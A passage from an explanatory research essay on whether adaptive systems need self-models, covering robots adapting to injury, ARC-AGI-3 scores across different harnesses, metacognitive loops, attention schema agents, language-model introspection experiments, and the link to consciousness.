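Leung and colleagues also trained a plastic network for a gecko-like robot with 16 joints, again without damage during training. The real robot walked at about 12 centimetres per second on flat ground and 6 on uneven wooden blocks. It walked at about 5 with all the joints of one leg frozen, and about 4 with both front legs frozen. They did not run the other networks on this robot, so some of the speed it kept may come from a gait that tolerates a stiff leg rather than from the network's plasticity.

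The connection strengths went through a repeating cycle as the robots walked, and the cycle stopped when someone lifted the beetle-like robot off the ground. The changes in the connections therefore seem to be part of what produces the rhythm of walking, rather than a record of the damage. They are more like the switch settings of Ashby's homeostat than a stored figure for the length of a leg. The cycle had a somewhat different shape when both front legs were frozen, so an observer might be able to infer something about the damage from it. Leung and colleagues did not alter the cycle to see how the robot would respond.

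### A policy that tolerates amputation

*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes modular robots that can lose most of their bodies and keep moving. Each module is two rods joined by a motorised sphere. It has its own battery and sensors and can roll by itself. Five modules make a four-legged robot, with one as the spine.

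Yu and colleagues trained separate expert policies for the intact robot, for robots missing one leg or both hind legs, and for a single module. They then trained one transformer to imitate all the experts, using only the last 60 time steps (about three seconds) of sensor readings and commands. The network received no information about which modules were still attached. After an amputation, it kept sending commands to the severed leg and receiving its readings.

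The researchers say that the network could not explicitly detect damage and had to learn to identify disturbances in the effects of its actions. It may have had an easier clue, since the tilt and rotation readings from a loose leg no longer change together with those from the rest of the body.

In training, amputation always removed a whole module. In the tests, Yu and colleagues cut legs at random points along their length, much like a leg that snaps a third of the way along. They also removed two diagonally opposite legs or three legs, and cut the power to one or two motors, none of which had happened in training. They tested three kinds of amputation on the physical robot and the other cases in simulation. The robot nearly always covered more ground with the new policy than with its original one, and when undamaged it was about as fast with either.

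The original policy is a weak baseline because it had only controlled an intact body. An expert trained for each new injury would have been a better comparison, because it would show how much performance the general policy loses. Still, the experiment clearly shows a fixed network coping with injuries outside its training without any separate diagnosis or search.

### Unfamiliar games

A system with a familiar body, or no body, can also face an unfamiliar task. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to act to discover the rules and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games.

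Language models don't change their weights while they play, so whatever they learn about a game must be in the text or reasoning they retain. They score higher if they learn quickly. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is the number of actions the second-best of ten first-time human players needed, divided by the number the model needed, then squared, up to a maximum of 1. If that player took 10 actions, a model that took 20 would score 25 per cent, and one that took 100 would score 1 per cent. A total of 60 per cent therefore does not mean that a model won 60 per cent of the games.

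When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for Astra on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. That score and the one below were both records at the time.

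Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the Provider Adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. Comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with another model's standard score therefore mixes a difference between models with a difference in the earlier information available to them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, made this mistake by comparing Astra's score with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness.

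Both harnesses run the same model, so the gap between their scores is useful evidence about adaptation. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, far above its best standard result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an earlier example. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. As with LocoFormer, a model with fixed weights seems to adapt well only when it has access to enough of its past.

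How novel the games are depends on the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller, and it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Familiarity also matters for the people who write harnesses. In a test at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's builders knew and 0 per cent on one they didn't.

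We can't tell from these scores whether a model used a self-model, since they depend only on the number of actions it took. Astra's notes are more informative. One reads "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. This looks like the marker on a map that Hauser describes, although it marks a piece in a game and not the language model that moves it. Astra may also have chosen its moves in some other way, with little effect from the note. Someone could check by changing the coordinates in the note and seeing whether the next move changed to match, but ARC Prize reports no such test.

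### Four tests for an implicit self-model

LocoFormer's memory must contain something that depends on the body it controls, or it could not respond differently to similar readings from different bodies. Whether this amounts to an implicit self-model depends on what the information stands for and what it does. Four tests would help to settle this for any feature of the body, such as a weak motor:

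1. An observer can recover the feature from the system's behaviour.
2. An observer can read the feature from the system's internal activity.
3. Altering that activity changes the behaviour as a real change in the feature would.
4. The activity can be wrong about the feature, and experience then corrects it.

Recovering a feature from behaviour is the weakest of these. Richens and colleagues recovered a world model this way, but a lookup table with the same policy would have given them the same result. With a robot, the observer should also look at the controller's commands rather than the robot's movements, because a weak motor changes how the robot moves even if the controller has no memory.

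To read a feature such as motor strength from a network's internal activity, researchers would record that activity while the network controls many robots, train a simple classifier on it to tell weak motors from normal ones, and test the classifier on new robots. They should also train a second classifier on only the current sensor readings. If it does just as well, the network's activity may only repeat information from the sensors. Even if the activity contains more than that, the network might not use the extra information, in which case it is not a self-model.

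Researchers could deal with that problem by taking a robot with a working motor and replacing its internal activity with that of a robot whose motor is weak. If the activity represents the motor, the first robot should switch to the cautious gait. If it falls over instead, the activity matters for something, but it doesn't necessarily represent the motor.

Suppose that, in the worked example, someone replaces the weak motor after the robot has stumbled twice. The robot's memory still implies a 0.88 probability that the motor is weak, so it walks cautiously when it doesn't need to. One clean step lowers this probability to 0.61, a second to 0.26 and a third to 0.07, so the robot returns to its normal gait after the second step.

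This correction would be much slower after a long run of bad luck, because the calculation assumes that a motor's condition never changes. After 100 stumbles in a row, the robot would need 137 clean steps before it resumed its normal gait. A network whose memory covers only the last few seconds avoids this delay because the old stumbles drop out, so a limited memory can be an advantage when the body may change.

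### What the tests would show about LocoFormer

| Test | Evidence so far | Missing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable from behaviour | The robot walks with locked wheels and rolls with free ones | Working out a feature, such as leg length, from the commands alone |
| Readable from internal activity | Activity separates four humanoid bodies within five seconds | Reading a particular feature on bodies that the classifier was not trained on |
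| Altering activity changes behaviour | None | Copying one robot's memory into another |
| Wrong and then corrected | The robot tips over its locked knee, then adapts | Following the activity before and after the change |

Liu and colleagues plotted how the average output of the network's second layer changed over time in 4,096 simulated runs with four versions of a humanoid robot. The outputs for the four bodies looked much alike in the first second but had formed four distinct clusters by five seconds.

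The clusters don't establish that the network has "embodiment-specific internal models", as Liu and colleagues describe them. Different bodies move differently and produce different sensor readings, so some separation would appear even in a network that stored nothing about them. The clusters separate slowly, which suggests that memory plays a part, but the activity could represent the robot's height, its weight or just the gait it has settled into. In the ForkWorld maze, by contrast, a classifier identified one particular fact, whether the agent's commands were swapped.

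The behaviour after each change of body looks like error and correction, but the evidence for this is stronger in some cases than in others. A robot's sensors directly detect that a wheel isn't turning, so a controller with a very short memory could switch between walking and rolling. The robot without lower legs is harder to explain this way, because it had the same sensors from the start and still needed several seconds to find a way of moving. The two-legged robot that walked on its third attempt is the most suggestive case, because its controller's weights hadn't changed since its first fall. To confirm that memory made the difference, Liu and colleagues would have to erase it before the third attempt and see whether the robot fell again, which they don't report doing.

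Altering the activity would be fairly easy, because software can copy LocoFormer's memory, which is a store of past activity. Researchers could lock the wheels of one robot, wait until it walked, and copy its memory into an identical robot with free wheels. If the second robot began to walk, then returned to rolling once it sensed its wheels turning, the memory would have passed two tests at once. Researchers should also copy the memory of a robot slowed by soft ground. If that also made the second robot walk, the memory would represent difficulty in rolling rather than the wheels.

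LocoFormer has therefore not fully passed any of the four tests, though nothing suggests that it would fail them. Its success is good evidence that engineers don't have to build in a self-model, but not that the trained network lacks one, so it doesn't yet support either side of the dispute.

### Whether the argument becomes true by definition

Someone who doubts that self-models are necessary could object that this search can have only one result. Any network that adapts to its body must have different internal states for different bodies, at least when those bodies require different actions. Yamin and colleagues proved something close to this. If any such difference counts as a self-model, then every adaptable system has one, and the third premise can have no counterexample. But the premise would then be uninformative, because it would mean only that a system must change internally to change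 what it does.

The objection is fair when researchers call any useful state an internal model. It is weaker against the four tests, because a system can adapt and still fail them. The homeostat, for example, recovered from faults, but it chose its settings at random. The same fault could therefore lead to many different settings, and an observer could not reliably tell from a setting which fault had occurred.

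The tests can produce false positives if researchers vary only the body. On a still day and a flat road, a cruise control's running total would pass all four as a model of a rubbing brake, although it responds to wind in the same way. Researchers therefore need to vary the surroundings too, and check that the internal state changes with the body rather than the surroundings. Nobody has reported doing this for LocoFormer.

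Information about the body is also difficult to distinguish from a correction to the motor commands. After the knee locked, LocoFormer's memory might have contained the equivalent of "one knee is stiff" or only "lean further back". Either could be read from the memory, affect the gait, and disappear when the knee came free. Changing the task could help tell them apart. LocoFormer takes commands for speed and direction, so researchers could lock the knee while the robot walks forwards, let it adapt, and then tell it to turn or back up. If it did so well at once, its memory would contain something about the knee that applied to several movements. If it had to adapt again each time, it had probably learned only how to correct one gait. Some cases are likely to fall in between, with a correction that helps with some movements and not others.

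The answer may also differ from one feature to another. Training rewards a network for distinguishing a stiff knee from a slippery floor only if the two call for different movements. If the same cautious gait suits both, the best policy doesn't need to identify the cause, and researchers might find no self-model of the knee even if the robot walks well.

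## Models of one's own attention and knowledge

An undamaged robot can still fail because it lacks information, attends to the wrong thing or keeps using a method that has stopped working. *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) describes how, in a contest called the DARPA Grand Challenge, a robot ran into a fence its sensors could not detect. It registered no obstacle, so it kept trying to drive forwards until people shut it down to save its motors. A simple check on whether it was moving would have revealed the problem, even if nobody had anticipated fences the sensors would miss.

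People often notice such failures easily. Schmill, Oates and colleagues, in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, attribute this to people's explicit expectations about a machine. They favour giving the machine expectations of its own. Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking *metacognition*.

### Programs that inspect themselves

In *Matter, Mind, and Models*, an early essay on artificial intelligence reprinted in 1968, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued that a creature uses an internal model of the world to answer questions about experiments it hasn't performed, and a model of itself to answer questions about itself. His argument is about answering questions, and a creature could cope well with unforeseen situations without being able to do that.

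Doyle (1980), in *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, comes closer to the argument for self-models. Doyle argues that because the world keeps changing, a system must adapt to survive, by changing either its surroundings or itself. To do that effectively, it must think about what to do, including about its own thinking. Doyle concludes that intelligent machines should reason about their own organisation.

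The last step is the doubtful one, because Ashby's homeostat changed itself effectively without any reasoning. But Doyle also makes the practical argument that a program with many facts must decide which inferences are worth making, because it can draw far more conclusions than it has time for. This difficulty stopped Dennett's second robot from moving. A program that reasons about its own inferences might solve it, though in a familiar domain fixed priorities could too.

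Doyle's design, called SEAN, stores each inference as a statement. If the program infers Q from P, it records that step as a reason for Q, and it keeps Q only while at least one reason for it is valid. If it later finds that the step doesn't apply in the present circumstances, it adds a second reason that defeats the first. In Doyle's example, a robot finds that chivalry is a reason to hold a door open for a woman, then finds that she might be insulted by chivalry, which counts against that reason. The program can also examine how it built a faulty skill and repair the plan behind it. Doyle warns that this takes an unusually large amount of time and storage, and so leaves most steps to procedures that run without inspection.

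In the 1990s John McCarthy gave another reason for self-inspection in *Making Robots Conscious of Their Mental States*. A robot should be able to conclude that it doesn't know something and that more thinking won't help, so that it looks or asks instead. This takes very little self-knowledge in easy cases. Anderson and colleagues describe a program for directing trains that received the command "Send the Metro to Boston", failed to find "Metro" in its dictionary and asked what the word meant. It could decide to ask just because the search had failed. If the program might be able to work out the answer to a question, it would also have to estimate its own chances of success.

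A machine may also need to mark which facts concern itself. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, imagine a robot named JP-B4 that sees oil on the floor. If another robot is leaking, JP-B4 should find it and tow it to the repair shop, but if JP-B4 is leaking, it should drive itself there. Storing the sentence "I am leaking oil" isn't enough, because if the towing procedure treats "I" as just another robot's name, JP-B4 will go looking for a robot called I. On this account, a symbol stands for the robot itself because it is connected to the parts that produce the robot's actions.

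Their conclusion is sound, but it applies only to a system that must respond differently to the same fact depending on whether it is about the system or something else. Such a system needs some way to tell the two cases apart. A robot whose only oil sensor measures its own tank doesn't need this, because every reading is about the robot.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Perlis (2010), in *BICA and Beyond*, argues that anomalies, like the complications at Turing's traffic lights, are too varied for designers to list in advance. Anderson and Perlis had proposed an alternative, the *metacognitive loop*, in *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement* (2005). In Perlis's later version it has five parts:

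1. The system has expectations about how things will go.
2. It compares them with what it observes and notes any mismatch.
3. It assesses what might explain the mismatch.
4. It chooses a response, such as trying again, asking for help or retraining one of its parts.
5. It revises its expectations where necessary.

Perlis suspects that a small set of anomaly types and responses would suit almost every domain. Designers would then need two short lists, one of things to monitor and one of remedies, instead of an endless list of possible problems. Anderson and colleagues argue that the list of things to monitor is manageable because, although the world is vast, the system is small and its designers know how to measure its performance.

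They tested the loop on a learner in a simulated grid of 8 by 8 squares, with rewards in two opposite corners. The learner used Q-learning, a standard method that stores a value, *Q*, for each action in each square. When action *a* in square *s* brings reward *r* and leads to square *s′*, the learner updates the value to

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*(*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)),

where max *Q*(*s′*, *b*) is the value of the best next action, *b*. Anderson and colleagues set the learning rate *α* to 0.5 and the discount on later rewards, *γ*, to 0.9. The learner took the action with the highest value 95 per cent of the time and otherwise moved at random.

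After 10,000 actions, the experimenters abruptly changed the rewards, for example from 10 and −10 to −10 and 10. An ordinary Q-learner can recover, but only slowly. Ignoring later rewards, the value of stepping into the corner that used to be good falls from 10 to 0 after one visit and to −5 after two. But the learner still heads towards that corner from more distant squares because of the values it learned there earlier. It has also learned to avoid the other corner, so it rarely discovers that the reward there has improved.

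The simplest loop erased all the stored values after three unexpected rewards in a row, so the learner started over. A more sensitive loop also detected an anomaly if a reward took three times as long as usual to arrive or if the average reward fell to 85 per cent of its expected level. The most elaborate loop estimated how serious the anomalies were and either erased the values or temporarily increased the number of random moves. The table shows average reward after the change as a fraction of the best possible, across 22 kinds of change with 20 runs each.

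| Learner | Performance after the change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learner | 0.530 |
| Starts afresh after three unexpected rewards | 0.545 |
| Starts afresh, with more sensitive detection | 0.546 |
| Makes many random moves for 2,000 actions | 0.510 |
| Makes random moves that gradually become rarer | 0.526 |
| Chooses its response by the seriousness of the anomaly | 0.567 |

The best loop improved the average by only 7 per cent. The benefit was much greater after large changes, but the simplest loop made performance worse after small ones. When rewards of 19 and 21 changed places, that loop erased values that were still nearly right. The sensitive loop sometimes erased them three or four times in one run. The ranking also depends on when performance is measured. In the last 2,000 actions, the learner that had made the most random moves scored 0.70 and the ordinary one 0.60, so exploration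 that had looked wasteful was starting to improve performance.

Anderson and colleagues give a condition for when monitoring is worthwhile. If the system makes *D* correct detections that each save *V*, and *F* false alarms that each lose *I*, then *DV* must exceed *FI*, leaving aside the resources monitoring uses. If a correct detection saves 400 points and a false alarm loses 100, monitoring is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than four false alarms for each correct detection.

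They conclude that the loop helps a learner that never stops exploring, but isn't necessary. They expect it to matter more for systems with fixed policies or in settings where random moves could be disastrous. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) extends the idea to a learner that monitors the stability of its own learning and controls when it learns.

The grid learner's expectations are a self-model only in the loose sense that the six-legged robot's predicted speeds were, since a fall in reward doesn't show whether the world or the learner has changed. The simplest loop resembles the homeostat, which also discarded its settings when a monitored quantity went wrong. The loop can also miss important changes, such as a corner the learner avoids becoming valuable, because the learner's rewards elsewhere stay as expected.

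Perlis describes a program for a tank game that made more use of its own record. It could capture disabled gun posts but had no plan for working ones, and a working post destroyed its tank at the first encounter. The program compared its successes with its failures and found that only posts with intact armour had destroyed the tank. It had no information about which of its actions could damage armour, so it ranked them by a rule of thumb and tried them until it found that shooting worked. This required the program to keep track of what its own actions had done and which effects were still unknown. The situation was novel to the program because its designers had supplied the method of comparison but not the answer. Perlis reports one successful scenario and does not say how often the method works.

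### A model of attention

A system that can process only part of its input has to choose which part. Attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues have developed since 2011, proposes that the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention, the attention schema, to help control it. The model is supposed to help when you direct your attention deliberately. The paper *Attention schema theory* (2025) compares this to moving your own arm, which requires a model of the arm, and compares a sudden noise that grabs your attention to someone else pushing your arm, which doesn't.

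Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested the idea with a simple game of catch. A ball falls through a 10 by 10 pixel field in ten time steps. The ball is a black pixel, but every other pixel has a 50 per cent chance of turning black at each step, so the ball is hidden by the noise. The agent has a 3 by 3 pixel attention window with no noise inside. It must keep the window on the ball, which changes direction at an unpredictable moment, and move a paddle to catch the ball.

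The attention schema was a second field of 10 by 10 pixels, in which a black square showed where the window was. It contained no information about the ball. The agent gained half a point for each step with the ball in the window and lost half a point for each step without it, so a score of 3.5 means it tracked the ball for 8.5 of the ten steps.

The researchers trained five agents on 150,000 games each. With the schema, the agents' tracking scores approached 3.5, and they caught about 70 per cent of the balls. When the researchers blanked out the schema in tests during training, performance fell sharply, as expected, because the agents had learned to depend on it. The more important test used agents that never had a schema, and they reached a tracking score of only about 0.4, or 5.4 steps out of ten.

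One objection is that the agents without a schema lacked the information they needed. Wilterson and Graziano reply that the window's position is visible in the main field, as a clean patch surrounded by noise. This is true, but the patch is hard to identify. A random patch of nine pixels has a chance of 10/512, about 2 per cent, of containing at most one black pixel, as the real window does. The window could be in 64 places, so in a single picture an average of at least one other patch would look just as clean. The agents could compare up to ten pictures, which makes the problem solvable in principle, but a small network might not learn to do this.

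The agents' memory also held earlier pictures but not the moves they had made. An agent with a record of its moves could add them up to work out where the window was, much as a desert ant keeps track of its nest. That sum would itself mark where attention was, so it would show that the agent could build a self-model from a record of its own actions, not that it needed no self-model.

Wilterson and Graziano say they are not claiming that every agent would need an attention schema, and they accept that more training or a larger network might have made up for its absence. Their schema also does not meet this report's definition of a self-model, because it was an exact readout of the window's position and could never be wrong. The experiment is good evidence that information about attention can help a great deal, but it doesn't test whether an agent can maintain that information by itself.

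### Learning to keep track of attention

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) addressed this question with a modified version of the game in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema in controlling visuospatial attention*. Their second field also contained a black square, but the agent moved the square itself and could use it for anything. The square started each game in the same place as the window. The agent had no memory of earlier pictures, so the square was one of the few places it could keep information from one step to the next.

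Their scores convert into the following averages for games with 50 per cent noise.

| Agent | Steps with the ball in the window, out of 8 | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the square as it has learned to | 7.7 | 93% |
| Has a square that always copies the window | 7.7 | 94% |
| Has learned to use the square, but the square then moves at random | 4.9 | 49% |
| Trained without a square | 3.6 | 29% |

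The agent did as well with a square it had learned to move as with an exact copy of the window, even though the learned square didn't follow the window exactly. A separate network could work out the window's position from the square alone 61 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when the square moved at random. The figure was 60 per cent from the main field alone and 81 per cent from both together. Piefke and colleagues conclude that hints about attention can be enough.

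The square was most useful at intermediate levels of noise. If every pixel outside the window is black, the window is obvious, and if there is no noise, the ball is easy to see. This supports the limited claim that an agent benefits from tracking its attention when it must control that attention and can't easily see where it is directed. Piefke and colleagues add that a memory or a larger network might make the square less important.

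There is also some doubt about what the square represents. A trained agent nearly always keeps its window on the ball, so a record of the ball's movements would also predict the window's position. Researchers could test which one the square tracks by pushing the window off the ball in the middle of a game. If the square tracked the displaced window and helped the agent bring it back, the square would be an implicit self-model of attention. Until someone runs this test, the replication is better evidence for the value of a small memory than for a model of attention in particular.

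### What language models can report about themselves

Large language models describe themselves fluently, but they may have learned these descriptions from their training text. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. A model predicted its answers better than a second model that had been trained on those answers, which suggests that the first model had some information about itself that an outside observer lacked. But the method failed on more complex tasks and on tasks unlike those in training, the cases that matter most for coping with the unfamiliar.

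Two papers from 2025 give mixed evidence on whether language models have knowledge of themselves. In *Tell me about yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking although no training example had described them that way. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no evidence that models had special access to their own grammatical judgements. What a model said about a sentence predicted its own internal probabilities no better than it predicted those of a very similar model.

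Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic took a more direct approach in 2025, by changing a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) sets out the procedure. Researchers record a model's activity on text about a concept and subtract its activity on neutral text, which gives a vector **v**. In a later conversation they add a multiple of it to the activity **h** in one layer:

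**h′** = **h** + *α***v**.

Researchers then ask the model whether it detects an "injected thought" and what the thought is about. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false alarms.

Naming the concept is weak evidence by itself, because activity associated with bread could make a model mention bread even if the model isn't monitoring its internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarises a 2025 argument by Morris and Plunkett, who call this problem *causal bypassing*. The intervention produces a true report without going through the internal state the report is about. They consider detecting an injection more convincing than naming the concept, because a vector for bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injection.

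But detection has problems too. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the question about injected thoughts with factual questions whose correct answer was "no". In the small open models it tested, injection made "yes" more likely to the same extent for both kinds of question, across all 40 combinations of layer and strength. A low false-alarm rate without injection can't rule out a bias towards "yes", because the injection itself causes the bias. Claude Opus 4 is much larger, though, and may not share the problem. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) examined another possibility, that the model reacts to the preceding text because injection makes it look unusual. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that they could explain only some of the behaviour this way.

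*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* extended Lindsey's 50 concepts to 821 and scored detection separately from naming. It concludes that introspection does not depend on the content, so a model may detect an anomaly without identifying it. Detection alone could still be useful, since noticing a mismatch is also the first step of the metacognitive loop.

Some models seem to carry more information than this. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected one of nine concepts, stopped injecting it, and only then asked the model about it. The injection had less effect on answers to unrelated control questions, which counts against a general bias towards "yes". The researchers could recover up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept they had injected, or 52 per cent of the log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts. Ordinary evaluations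 missed this signal, so a model's stated answer can understate what its internal activity contains.

These experiments show that some models can sometimes report a change in their own activity. They don't show that this helps the models cope with anything, because the only task was to answer questions about the change. A more relevant experiment would inject a distracting concept while a model solved unfamiliar problems. The model's self-knowledge would have been useful if detecting the distraction let it correct for it and solve more problems, and if this advantage disappeared when researchers suppressed the detection signal. The researchers would also need to check that the model wasn't detecting the distraction by rereading its own strange output, which would require no access to its internal activity.

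### From a self-model to experience

Some philosophers and scientists connect self-models with consciousness, in the sense that there is something it is like to be the system. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in *Being No One* (2003) that there are no selves, only self-models. Some of these are *transparent*, meaning the system can't recognise them as models, so it takes itself to be the thing the model depicts. Metzinger thinks this is how the experience of being someone arises. A robot's corrected figure for the length of its leg doesn't come close to meeting his conditions, which also require the self-model to be part of a unified model of the present world.

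Graziano's account starts from what people believe about their own awareness. After an amputation, some people still feel a phantom limb because the brain's simplified model of the body still includes it. Wilterson and Graziano suggest that the attention schema is similarly simplified. It contains nothing about neurons and describes attention as a kind of vivid mental grasp of things, so people conclude that they have a non-physical inner experience. They call this a "caricature" of attention because attention itself is real. They answer both yes and no to the question of whether their ball-catching agent is conscious, because it has a simple version of the information that leads people to believe they are conscious but can't think or talk about that information.

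They also cite evidence that a stimulus people aren't aware of can attract their attention, but that they can't deliberately keep attention on it or suppress it when it is a distraction. This fits the theory, since awareness seems to accompany control of attention in the human brain. But a machine might control its attention by other means, so the evidence doesn't show that such a machine must be aware.

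The argument from self-models to experience needs a further premise, that any system with a certain kind of self-model has experience. Metzinger and Graziano each offer a version of this premise, but neither follows from the usefulness of self-models. Anderson and Perlis separate the two questions, and chose to discuss a robot because it could use a symbol for itself whether or not it had any experience. Someone who accepts Graziano's theory might deny that there is anything to explain beyond the information and the beliefs it produces, but an experiment on catching balls can't establish that philosophical position.

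The machine's output claiming awareness can't easily supply the missing premise either. On Graziano's theory, people claim to be aware because of what their attention schemas contain. A language model can produce the same claim because its training text contains many examples of people making it.

Flexible behaviour is therefore weak evidence of consciousness if either the link from flexibility to a self-model or the link from a self-model to consciousness is weak. Suppose that half of all flexible systems have a self-model, that a tenth of those are conscious, and that no other flexible systems are. Then 5 per cent of flexible systems are conscious. If all flexible systems had a self-model and the same proportion of them were conscious, the figure would still be only 10 per cent. If every system with a self-model were conscious but only half of flexible systems had one, it would be 50 per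 cent. These numbers are invented, but anyone who infers consciousness from flexibility has to defend both links. The homeostat is evidence against the first, and a fruit fly's estimate of its own size is a reason not to assume the second.
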